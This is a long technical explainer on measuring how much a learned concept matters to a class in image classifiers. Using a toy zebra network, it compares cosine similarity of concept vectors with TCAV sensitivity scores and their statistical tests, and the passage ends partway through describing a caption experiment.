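# Measuring how much one learned concept matters to another in a deep network

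## What it means to ask how much stripes matter to a zebra classifier

Concept-based interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network through properties people can name, such as "striped" or "furry", rather than through single pixels. Its standard example is an image classifier that recognises zebras. Engineers don't give the network a definition of a zebra. They train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal weights until it gets most of the labels right. The network may have learned that zebras are striped, and people who rely on it would like to know whether it did and how much its predictions depend on stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, made the question practical by using a trained network and a set of pictures of striped things to produce one number for the influence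 of stripes on the zebra prediction. That number depends on how influence is defined, and researchers use several definitions, which can give different results for the same network.

### Why a heatmap does not answer the question

The older way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map. It is a copy of the picture in which the brightest pixels are those that mattered most to the prediction. The simplest kind computes, for each pixel, how fast the zebra score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a photograph of a zebra, the bright area might well be the animal's flank. Those pixels contain the stripes, but also the short hair, the black-and-white colouring and part of the horse-like outline.

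Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a heatmap for a picture of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap was brightest on the bird's head, at the black eye and a red stripe. It didn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts had determined the classification, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call a heatmap an implicit explanation because the viewer has to supply the concept.

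A heatmap also covers only one picture. An explanation is local if it concerns a single input and global if it concerns a whole class or a whole model. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a scale, with explanations of a group of similar inputs in the middle. "Stripes matter to the class zebra" is a global claim, so to support it with heatmaps, someone has to look through many of them and decide what they have in common. Kim and colleagues give the example of heatmaps for two cat pictures, where the ears are brighter in one than in the other. A viewer can't tell from these two heatmaps how important ears are to the class cat as a whole.

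People are poor at judging from a heatmap how much a concept mattered, even when the task is easy. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, so that a network could use the object, the caption or both. They tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which it had used. Fifty online workers then looked at heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption had been. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Achtibat and colleagues asked lay viewers whether a thick black border had influenced a prediction. With heatmaps from a popular method, Integrated Gradients, viewers spotted a real influence in 54% of cases and correctly ruled one out in 50%. With Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmap methods,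 the figures were 75% and 53%, and with explanations that also identified the concept they were 89% and 73%. Both teams were promoting an alternative of their own, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. But both tasks favoured heatmaps, because a caption or border occupies its own pixels, whereas stripes share theirs with the animal's flank.

### Layers, scores and concept directions

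A deep network processes an image in stages called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The list of numbers a layer outputs for an image is the image's activation at that layer, and it may be many thousands of numbers long. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit, which the network then converts into a probability. If f(x) is the activation of image x at a chosen layer, and h is everything the network computes after that layer to reach the zebra score, then the zebra score is h(f(x)).

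The gradient of h is a list with one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which the zebra score changes when that number changes and the others stay fixed. If the entry for the twelfth number is 0.5, then raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The gradient describes the score only near the activation where it is computed, and the slope may be quite different after a large step.

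To find a direction for "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and photographs of other things, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each photograph's activations are a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has numbers. The researcher fits a linear classifier to these points, which finds a flat boundary that separates the striped examples from the rest as well as possible. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is a concept direction for "striped". A concept direction found this way is called a concept activation vector, or CAV. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) also describes a simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of the other photographs from the average activation of the striped ones. The two methods can give different directions.

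The procedure does not change the network, and "striped" does not have to be one of the network's classes. A few easily found images can be enough. To test the class dumbbell, Kim and colleagues learned each concept from 30 pictures found with a search engine. But they also point out that a randomly chosen set of images yields a direction too, so finding a stripe direction is not in itself evidence that the network represents stripes.

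Experimental evidence supports representing stripes as a direction in activation space rather than as a single unit of the network that responds to them. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, compared directions with single units in VGG16, a widely used image classifier. For each of 1,000 classes, they found the single unit most often active for that class and set it to a very high value. The probability of the correct class rose by about one in a million on average. When they kept only the units that weigh most in the direction for the class, it rose by 0.19. The comparison is not quite even, because the first edit changes one number and the second changes many, but a randomly scrambled version of the second edit also had almost no effect. The result does not establish that every concept corresponds to one straight direction, and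 some researchers represent a concept as a region of activation space instead.

### Decodable, used, and right about the world

"The network has learned about stripes" can mean that the concept can be decoded from its activations, that the network uses the concept, or that the network is right to use it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A concept is decodable at a layer if a simple classifier can predict it from the activations there. To test this, researchers train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on some of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to examine what the individual layers of a network do. Probing soon became popular. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that work from 2016 to 2019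 produced a rich catalogue of information that activations contain, but that one has to consider carefully what the presence of this information implies.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) suggests that not much follows from being able to decode a property from a network's activations. Hermann and Lampinen generated pictures of simple shapes in various textures and colours and ran them through AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, before any training. The weights were random, yet a linear decoder recovered the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. An untrained network has learned nothing, so the colour in its activations is left over from the input. They then trained networks to sort the pictures by shape, by texture or by colour alone. Properties irrelevant to the task became harder to decode, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

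Information can also be present in one layer and gone by the end. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a particular artefact, the image of a microscope lens, then gave it photographs that had one. The early layers encoded the lens, but the network had filtered it out by the fourth layer before the output. In a second network, trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma pictures, the lens accounted for a large share of the representation all the way to the class score. A probe on an early layer could find the lens in both networks, although only the second had learned to treat it as a sign of cancer.

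A network uses a concept if changing only that concept would change the class score. Testing this requires examining what the network does with the activation after the layer in question, which a probe does not do. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) reports a direct check on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Linear probes could read the image's class from some inner layers with good accuracy, but when the researchers perturbed the patches, the probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision. *Why Fake?* (2026), which studies networks that detect faked images, makes the same distinction, with one map of where a concept is present in the image and another of how much it adds to the score.

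A network can rely on a concept to different degrees, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it uses the concept does not show how much. Achtibat and colleagues examined a classifier that recognised a picture of a safe partly by the watermark printed across it. They switched off the 20 filters that responded most to the watermark, one after another, and concluded that these filters helped the prediction but did not decide it.

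The watermark is also an example of a network relying on something that is wrong about the world, since safes do not come with watermarks. Kim and colleagues describe a medical case, in which a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. They found that one type of aneurysm had fairly high importance for grade 1, although doctors take that sign to indicate a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight at grade 1. Measurements on a network alone can show that it uses a concept, such as stripes for zebras, but judging whether that use is correct requires knowledge of the subject, which in this case came from the doctor.

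### Five quantities behind one word

"Matters" can stand for at least five different quantities:

- Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two concept directions, for instance those for "striped" and "zebra", and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
- Sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activation moves slightly along the stripe direction.
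- Contribution is the part of the zebra score that a method credits to stripes, relative to a stated baseline such as an image without any.
- Causal effect is the average change in the output when someone adds or removes stripes and holds everything else fixed.
- The share among correlated concepts is the fraction of the total importance that falls to stripes once they have to divide it with whatever tends to occur alongside them, such as hooves or savanna.

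These quantities can't be compared directly because their units differ. A cosine and a share are pure numbers, a sensitivity is measured in points of score per unit of activation, and a contribution is measured in points of score. They also differ in scope. Similarity compares two directions without using any particular image or class score. Sensitivity and contribution are computed for one image at a time, so a claim about zebras in general requires pooling them across images. The TCAV score, for example, is the fraction of zebra images whose sensitivity to stripes is positive.

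### A network of three numbers

In a real network nobody knows the correct answer in advance, which makes it hard to tell whether two measures disagree because one of them is faulty or because they measure different things. An artificial network small enough to write out in full removes that difficulty. Suppose that a layer outputs just three numbers for each image: s for the amount of stripes, h for how horse-like the shape is, and g for the amount of grass. Each concept direction is then one of the three axes, with stripes at (1, 0, 0), horse shape at (0, 1, 0) and grass at (0, 0, 1). The rest of the network computes the zebra score as

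zebra score = 4·min(s, 1) + 2h

where min(s, 1) is whichever of s and 1 is smaller. Four zebra photographs produce the following activations and scores.

| Image | Stripes (s) | Horse shape (h) | Grass (g) | Zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A and B are ordinary zebras on grass, C stands on bare ground, and D has faint stripes.

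Grass is decodable in this network, but the network doesn't use it. You can read g from the activation and pick out image C, but g is not in the formula for the score. Grass appears in three of the four zebra pictures, and this kind of correlation, known as confounding, can make an unused concept look important.

Once s reaches 1, more stripes add nothing to the score, although removing the stripes would lower it. This is called saturation, and A, B and C are all saturated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a curve of the same shape to test methods that explain a network by its gradients. Their example was f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). ReLU is a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

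The formula fully describes the network, including how much it really relies on each concept (the ground truth). Yet the measures give different results for how much the stripes matter in these four images.

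## Similarity between concept directions

Gu and Tresp used the cosine between the directions for stripes and zebra to measure how important one concept is to the other. Computing it requires only example images and their activations at one layer, with no gradients. The cosine measures how much the two concepts activate the same units, but it doesn't show whether the zebra score depends on those units.

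### Semantic vectors

Gu and Tresp call their concept directions semantic vectors. The vector for "zebra" comes from a set of zebra photographs in four steps:

1. Binarise each photograph's activation by replacing every positive number with 1 and leaving the zeros as they are. The result records which units were active, but not how strongly.
2. Divide each binarised activation by its length, so that it has length 1.
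3. Add up the results for all the photographs. Call the sum A.
4. Divide A by its own length, |A|, to get the semantic vector v.

Gu and Tresp binarise because earlier researchers had concluded that meaning is encoded in which units are active rather than in their precise values. The first division gives every photograph the same weight, so a cluttered photograph that activates many units can't dominate the sum.

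The direction A/|A| has the highest total cosine similarity to the photographs' binarised activations. For any direction u of length 1, this total is the dot product of u with A, because the cosine between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product. The dot product equals |A| cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and A. It is largest when θ is zero, which happens only when u is A/|A|.

The relevance of concept a to concept b is then cos(v_a, v_b), the cosine between their semantic vectors.

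### The cosine in the network of three numbers

In the small zebra network, images A, B and D have some stripes, some horse shape and some grass, so each binarises to (1, 1, 1). Image C has no grass and binarises to (1, 1, 0). Dividing each vector by its length gives (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) for A, B and D and (0.707, 0.707, 0) for C. The four vectors add up to (2.439, 2.439, 1.732), and dividing this sum by its length, 3.860, gives the zebra vector (0.632, 0.632, 0.449). The directions for stripes, horse shape and grass are the three axes, so their cosines with zebra are the vector's entries: 0.632 for stripes, 0.632 for horse shape and 0.449 for grass.

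| Concept | Cosine with zebra | Points in the zebra score of image A |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.63 | 4 |
| Horse shape | 0.63 | 2 |
| Grass | 0.45 | 0 |

Stripes and horse shape have the same cosine, 0.63, although stripes add twice as many points to the score. Grass has a cosine of 0.45 only because it appears in most of the photographs. The calculation doesn't use the formula for the score, so the cosine for stripes would still be 0.63 if the network subtracted 4·min(s, 1) instead of adding it, which would make stripes count against zebra.

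Part of the tie comes from binarising the activations, which treats the faint stripes of image D like the bold ones of image A. Averaging the raw activations instead gives cosines of 0.79 for stripes, 0.49 for horse shape and 0.37 for grass. The order looks better, but only because stripes happen to have larger activations in these photographs, and a large activation need not have a large effect on the score. The measure also still assigns some importance to grass.

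The cosine is also symmetric, so it assigns the same relevance to stripes for zebra as to zebra for stripes. Importance is usually asymmetric. A network might need the concept of stripes to recognise a zebra, but not the concept of a zebra to recognise a striped shirt. The TCAV score, which uses the gradient of the class score, is asymmetric.

Another limitation of binarised vectors is that they contain no negative numbers, so the cosine between two of them can't fall below 0 and no concept can come out as opposed to a class. Unrelated concepts should also be expected to score above 0. Suppose that every image activates a random 30% of a layer's units. The cosine between two binarised images is then about 0.3. But a semantic vector averages over many images. With 100 random images in each set, every unit is active about equally often, so the two vectors are nearly flat and their cosine is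 about 0.98. Real activations aren't random, but units that are active for almost any photograph also raise the cosine between unrelated concepts. To interpret a cosine of, say, 0.7, you would need a null distribution, meaning the range of cosines that unrelated sets of images produce in that layer, which Gu and Tresp's method doesn't include.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows a closely related fault in using cosines to match single units to concepts. In a bird classifier with units whose concepts were known in advance, adding 1 to every activation made the cosine very poor at picking out the right concept but left the other measures unchanged. The next layer could cancel this constant, so it doesn't matter to what the network does. The paper recommends subtracting the mean from each list of numbers before taking the cosine, which turns it into the Pearson correlation.

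Centring would bring the cosine of the two random sets down to about 0, but it doesn't fix the zebra example. The centred figures are 0.5 for stripes, 0.5 for horse shape and −1 for grass, which wrongly suggests that grass is strong evidence against a zebra. Grass gets a negative figure only because it is less frequent than the other two, though all three are frequent, and the calculation still leaves out the score.

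### Tests on VGG16

Gu and Tresp computed vectors in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, a layer that combines information from the whole image. The vectors represented the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the network, and 47 textures, 10 materials and 11 colours from three other collections. As a first check, they looked at the held-out images whose activations lay closest to each vector. These images showed the right class, texture or material, but not the right colour.

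These vectors were also used in the experiment where keeping only a class's most heavily weighted units raised the probability of that class by 0.193, compared with 0.000004 for the scrambled version. It is unclear how those units were chosen. As printed, the method keeps units whose entries in the class vector are above 0.5, but the squares of the entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so at most three entries can be that large. The threshold may have applied to something else, such as the share of images in which each unit is active. The experiment supports the vectors for single classes, but it didn't involve pairs of concepts, so it is no evidence that the cosine between two vectors measures importance.

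The main result for pairs is that stripes were the texture closest to zebra. This and similar findings agree with common sense, as Gu and Tresp say. But photographs of zebras contain stripes whether or not the network relies on them, so a network that recognised zebras by their outline could produce the same ranking. The ranking partly makes up for the missing null distribution, since a texture picked at random would come first only once in 47 times. Even so, some texture has to come first for every class. When Gu and Tresp used the nearest texture and material to explain single predictions, a stone wall was labelled "cracked" and "stone", but a dalmatian was labelled "plastic" and a streetcar "porous". They had to judge by eye that the last two were inappropriate, because the cosine did not show that nothing on the list fitted.

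Gu and Tresp also plotted the 1,000 class vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. Living things and artefacts formed separate clusters, and the living things split further into groups such as birds, much as in ImageNet's category hierarchy. They conclude that VGG16 has learned the hierarchy. But birds also look alike, so a network that grouped its classes purely by appearance could produce much the same plot.

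### Whether the network ignores colour

Gu and Tresp concluded from the failure of the colour vectors that colour is not essential to deep image classifiers. To check this, they converted ImageNet's validation images to greyscale. They report that the accuracy of VGG16 and AlexNet did not drop significantly, without giving figures, and that retraining recovered whatever was lost. The retraining result is weak support for their conclusion because, although it shows that greyscale images contain enough information to tell the classes apart, a retrained network may have learned to use cues that the original did not.

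Other measurements of how much colour matters give conflicting results. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), converting images to greyscale raised the error of VGG-M, a relative of VGG16, from 27.5% to 51.1% on a subset of ImageNet, which suggests that colour is not dispensable. But in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), greyscale lowered accuracy by an average of only 4.81% for three networks and by 1.88% for people. That test used 16 broad categories, which may explain much of the difference, since you need colour less to tell a bear from a bottle than to tell one finch from another.

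The results in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2020) fit this explanation. Singh, Bay and Mirabile trained networks on six datasets and tested them on greyscale images. Networks trained from scratch on 200 bird species lost far more accuracy than those trained on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the dependence on colour. Reliance on colour also depends on what the images show. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found that networks for ordinary photographs rely most on shape, whereas those for medical images rely more on colour.

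All these tests infer reliance from lost accuracy. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that the loss also depends on how much useful information the alteration destroys. Ranking colour against shape or texture is therefore risky, but an error rate that nearly doubles is still evidence of reliance on colour. Gu and Tresp's general claim is therefore too strong. They showed only that their method found no usable colour directions in one late layer of VGG16. Binarising may partly explain this result, if the layer represents colour by how active its units are rather than by which ones are active.

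*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses the cosine as evidence about colour in CLIP, a newer network trained to match images with captions. It reports a cosine of about 0.90 between CLIP's outputs for a picture and its greyscale version, and treats this as a small displacement. The angle is about 26 degrees, and whether that is small depends on how far apart CLIP places two unrelated pictures.

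### Net2Vec and the choice of task

Researchers had compared concept directions by cosine before Gu and Tresp. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) studied mainly AlexNet, using over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and materials to whole scenes. For each concept, they learned a vector with one weight per filter, where a filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern at every position in the image. The weights can be negative, so the cosine between two concept vectors can also be negative.

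They learned the weights for two different tasks. In segmentation, the weighted filters have to mark the pixels that belong to a dog, and in classification they have to detect whether the image contains a dog at all. The nearest neighbours of "dog" in AlexNet's last convolutional layer were different in the two cases:

| Task | Nearest concepts to "dog", with cosines |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73 |
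| Classification | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52 |

The concepts most similar to a given concept were things of the same kind when the vectors came from segmentation, and parts of it when they came from classification. A likely reason is that a muzzle anywhere in the picture is good evidence of a dog, while marking a dog's pixels requires the features of its whole body, which resemble a cat's. This may also explain why "bedroom" was close to "headboard" (0.90) and "bed" (0.85) in the classification vectors. Both tasks used the same network and layer, so a statement that two concepts are similar is incomplete without the task that produced the vectors.

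Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors, as researchers do with word vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was nearest to "sky", but the cosine was only 0.17, and the next nearest concept, "patio", had 0.10. "Tree" minus "wood" was nearest to "plant", at 0.36.

Vectors from two networks can't be compared directly, because the networks have different filters. Fong and Vedaldi instead computed the cosines between all pairs of concepts within each network and compared the resulting tables. They included tables from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and Word2Vec, which derives word vectors from text. The classification vectors agreed better with these two than the segmentation vectors did. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies the same idea to three language models and 1,036 concepts, which makes 536,130 pairs. It concludes that one of the three models can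 stand in for the others for broad questions about which concepts lie near each other. However, two models that arrange concepts the same way could still use a concept differently in their outputs.

### Whether one vector per concept is enough

Comparing two concepts by cosine assumes that one vector can represent each of them. Gu and Tresp checked this by clustering the activations of each concept's images, and always found one cluster that contained most of the images. They then measured how widely the images scatter around the vector by computing the concept's diversity, which is 1 minus the average cosine between its semantic vector and its binarised images. For the four zebras in the small network, the average cosine is 3.860 / 4 = 0.965, so the diversity is 0.035.

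In VGG16, indigo buntings had very low diversity and weighing scales very high. The network tended to do worse on more varied classes. Across the 1,000 classes, diversity correlated with accuracy at −0.52, or −0.47 when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top five. A correlation of −0.52 means that diversity accounts for about 27% of the variation in accuracy between classes, though Gu and Tresp call the dependence strong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same average cosine to measure how well a shared steering vector approximates the change in activation for each individual example. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour.

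In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) tested the assumption more directly by computing a separate vector for every image. As in Net2Vec, the weights have to mark the concept's pixels, but each vector only has to separate the concept, such as a car, from the background of one image. They computed these vectors for six networks, including image classifiers and object detectors, and clustered them.

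The two detectors had separate clusters of "car" vectors for near, middle-distance and distant cars, while the four classifiers had only the near and middle-distance clusters. Different concepts also overlapped. When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors of 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals together, the share of vectors that belonged to the most common concept in their cluster ranged from 0.22 to 0.61, depending on the network and layer. More than 20% of the vectors' immediate neighbours belonged to another class. Cars, trucks and buses were among the concepts most often mixed up, partly because labelling errors marked some vehicles as both cars and trucks, and partly because "truck" covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

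These findings don't completely contradict Gu and Tresp's dominant clusters. ImageNet photographs mostly show one large object, while the street scenes and crowds in this study contain objects of every size. Mikriukov and colleagues also stress that a vector fitted to one image depends on the background, so the vector for a cat in front of a monitor ends up near those for other cats in front of monitors. Some of the scatter therefore comes from the background rather than the concept.

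Using a single vector caused a modest loss when marking a concept's pixels in new images. Averages over each cluster did about as well as Net2Vec's single vector or slightly better, while one average over all the images did worse. The loss can matter more when comparing concepts, because the cosine between a "car" vector and a "truck" vector compares two averages. It can't show whether the network represents all trucks as fairly similar to cars, or vans as very similar and semi-trailers as very different.

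## Sensitivity of a class score to a concept

Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to measure the influence of a concept, such as stripes, on a class prediction, such as zebra. TCAV counts how often moving an activation slightly towards stripes would raise the zebra score. Unlike the cosine between two concept directions, it takes into account the part of the network that turns an activation into a class score.

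### The TCAV algorithm

TCAV needs a trained network, one of its layers, a class and some pictures that show the concept. For stripes and zebras, the steps are:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for striped photographs from those for random ones, and scale the resulting CAV to length 1. Call it v.
2. For every zebra photograph x, compute the gradient of the zebra score at the activation of x, and take its dot product with v. The result is the sensitivity S(x).
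3. Report the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above 0. This is the TCAV score.

With f(x) for the activation and h for the rest of the network up to the zebra score, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The middle expression is the change in the score after a step of length ε along v, divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches the dot product on the right.

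Because v has length 1, S(x) also equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and v. TCAV therefore still compares the stripe direction with another direction, but that other direction is now the one in which the zebra score rises fastest, not the average activation of zebra photographs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a linear approximation of the second part of the network, made separately for each image. The TCAV score then combines these local results into one global number for the class.

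### The score in the network of three numbers

The zebra score in the small network is 4·min(s, 1) + 2h. Its gradient is (4, 2, 0) where s is below 1, and (0, 2, 0) where s is above 1 and more stripes don't raise the score. The concept directions are the three axes, so each sensitivity is one entry of the gradient.

| Image | Sensitivity to stripes | Sensitivity to horse shape | Sensitivity to grass |
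|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.25** | **1.0** | **0** |

TCAV scores grass correctly, unlike the cosine, which gave it 0.45. But it scores stripes far below horse shape, although stripes contribute four of the six points in image A's score. Images A, B and C are saturated, so a small push towards stripes doesn't change their scores. Only the faintly striped zebra in image D counts in favour of stripes.

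The score of 0 for grass is also easy to misread, because the TCAV score treats zero and negative sensitivities alike, as Schnoor and colleagues point out. The sensitivity to grass is exactly zero, but the score would be the same if the network subtracted points for grass. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, take a score near 1 to mean that the concept pushes predictions towards the class, one near 0.5 to mean no consistent effect, and a low one to mean a strong negative effect. On that scale, the 0 would wrongly suggest that grass counts strongly against zebra.

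They propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that maps a sensitivity far above zero to nearly 1, one far below zero to nearly 0, and one of exactly zero to 0.5. If the curve is steep enough to map a sensitivity of 2 to practically 1, horse shape still scores 1.0 in the small network. Grass moves to 0.5, which correctly marks it as neutral. Stripes move to 0.625, still well below horse shape, because the curve can't restore a slope that saturation has flattened.

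### Why a fraction of signs is not a size of effect

The TCAV score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity, and it doesn't measure how large the sensitivities are. If the small network gave horse shape a weight of 0.002 instead of 2, its TCAV score would still be 1.0. So a score of 0.9 for one concept and 0.6 for another doesn't mean that the first has a larger effect on the class score. The first may have a tiny positive effect on 90% of the images, while the second has a large positive effect on 60%.

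The fraction of positive signs can stay almost the same while the magnitude changes considerably. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the open-source interpretability library Captum, reports both measures for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. It uses 50 zebra photographs, 120 striped pictures and two sets of 120 random pictures. Across three layers and both random sets, the fraction was always 0.98 or 1.00, while the magnitude ranged from 1.08 to 2.20. In one layer, changing the random pictures halved the magnitude but left the fraction at 1.00.

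Reporting the average sensitivity instead would keep the information about size, provided that every concept direction has the same length. It would not fix saturation, because the average sensitivity in the small network is 1 for stripes and 2 for horse shape, which is still the wrong order. Captum reduces the effect of saturation by replacing the plain gradient with an average of gradients along a path from a baseline input to the image. The path from an activation of zero to image A passes through the region where stripes still add points, so the averaged sensitivity to stripes is 2 instead of 0. All four images then have a positive value, and the stripes score rises from 0.25 to 1.0. Two programs that both report a TCAV score can therefore measure different things.

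The fraction also changes its meaning near the end of a network. If every step after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for all images, and so is the sensitivity. A single direction can then score only 0 or 1, as Pfau, Young and colleagues point out for a closely related score in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021). This happens at the last convolutional block of GoogLeNet, because only an averaging step and one linear layer separate it from the class scores. An average of 0.9 over many retrained stripe directions there means that 90% of the directions had a positive sensitivity, and it gives no information about differences between zebras.

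### Testing a direction against chance

Any set of pictures yields a direction, so a high TCAV score may come from a meaningless direction. Scores also vary with the random photographs used to train the classifier. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the same analysis may give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. Each run produces one stripe direction and one TCAV score.

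They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares the average score with 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no consistent effect. The test divides the difference between the average and 0.5 by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. They also use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 2 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. They discard any concept that fails the corrected test.

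With 500 runs, this test is easy to pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, and any average more than about 0.01 away from 0.5 passes. The test can show that the score is not exactly 0.5, but a score of 0.52 is hardly evidence that stripes matter. The correction for two tests is also small, given that the zebra results alone cover three textures in many layers.

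Each run uses new random photographs but the same striped ones. If the striped photographs share some other property, such as being close-ups, all 500 directions may partly reflect that property, and the scores will then agree because of it. Consistency across runs shows that the result doesn't depend on the random photographs, but not that the direction stands for stripes.

Pfau and colleagues looked for false alarms by pairing seemingly unrelated concepts and classes, textures with the great white shark and colours with the apron. TCAV with its t-test reported a significant effect every time. Their own method, RCAV, moves the activation a fixed distance along the concept direction and records the change in the predicted probability. It also replaces the t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels among the example pictures, trains directions on the shuffled labels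 and records the resulting scores. A real concept's score has to exceed these to count as significant. RCAV raised false alarms in 5% of cases for aprons and 13% for sharks, and in none after a correction for multiple tests.

The permutation test accounts for much of this improvement, but not all of it. In the shark experiment, before any correction, the rates were:

| Test | TCAV's sensitivity | RCAV's fixed step |
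|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of meaningless directions aren't normally distributed and vary more than the t-test assumes. The false-alarm rates depend on a guess that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises a shark. Smooth grey skin is a texture too, so some of the alarms may have been correct. But a test that never returns a negative result can't separate concepts that matter from those that don't.

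Users may also run far fewer repetitions than the original 500. The example in Kim and colleagues' code sets the number of random experiments to 2. Captum uses four random sets and compares the scores for "striped" with the scores for "random" from the same classifiers. In a classifier with two categories, the random direction is the exact opposite of the striped one, so if stripes score 0.98, the random set scores 0.02. The comparison is therefore equivalent to testing the striped scores against 0.5 with every result counted twice, which inflates the t statistic by a factor of about 1.4.

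### Stripes against dots and zigzags

A direction that separates striped pictures from random photographs may partly capture the difference between a close-up of a pattern and an ordinary scene. Kim and colleagues often use relative directions instead, which contrast related concepts. For stripes, they train the classifier to separate striped pictures from a combined set of dotted and zigzagged ones. Features that all three kinds of picture share can't help the classifier, so the resulting direction should be more specific to stripes.

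The score then measures only whether the zebra score rises when the activation moves towards stripes and away from dots and zigzags. With only two concepts, the directions are opposites, so one concept can score high only if the other scores low. In the small network, the relative direction from horse shape to stripes is (1, −1, 0)/√2. The sensitivity along it is −1.41 for images A, B and C and +1.41 for D, so stripes score 0.25 and horse shape 0.75. Both concepts matter in this network, but relative scores of this kind cannot show that.

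Kim and colleagues applied relative directions to all the layers of GoogLeNet and to the last three blocks of Inception V3, a later network from the same family. "Striped" was important for zebras in both. In GoogLeNet, the texture concepts mattered in earlier layers, while the signal for a concept about people, in another class, grew stronger towards the output. Oddly, "dotted" also scored high for zebras at the third of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks, but it did not pass the significance test. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was always the most important of the three textures.

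Kim and colleagues count the removal of "dotted" as a success for the test. They call the result spurious because zebras don't have dots, but no independent measurement showed that GoogLeNet was insensitive to dots at that layer. When Pfau and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments on GoogLeNet, including the one on zebras, they found every TCAV result significant, so in their version the test filtered out nothing. They also note that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

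Captum's scores were likewise much higher for stripes than for zigzags and dots in three layers of GoogLeNet. The ranking therefore seems reproducible, but it could still be wrong about the network. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against confirmation bias, which they describe as judging an explanation by whether it names the features people would expect. The zebra ranking invites this bias because people expect stripes to matter for zebras.

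### The caption experiment

To check TCAV against a measurement rather than intuition, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on their captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different level of caption noise for each network. With no noise, the caption always named the object. At a noise level of 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures. They then used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the object.

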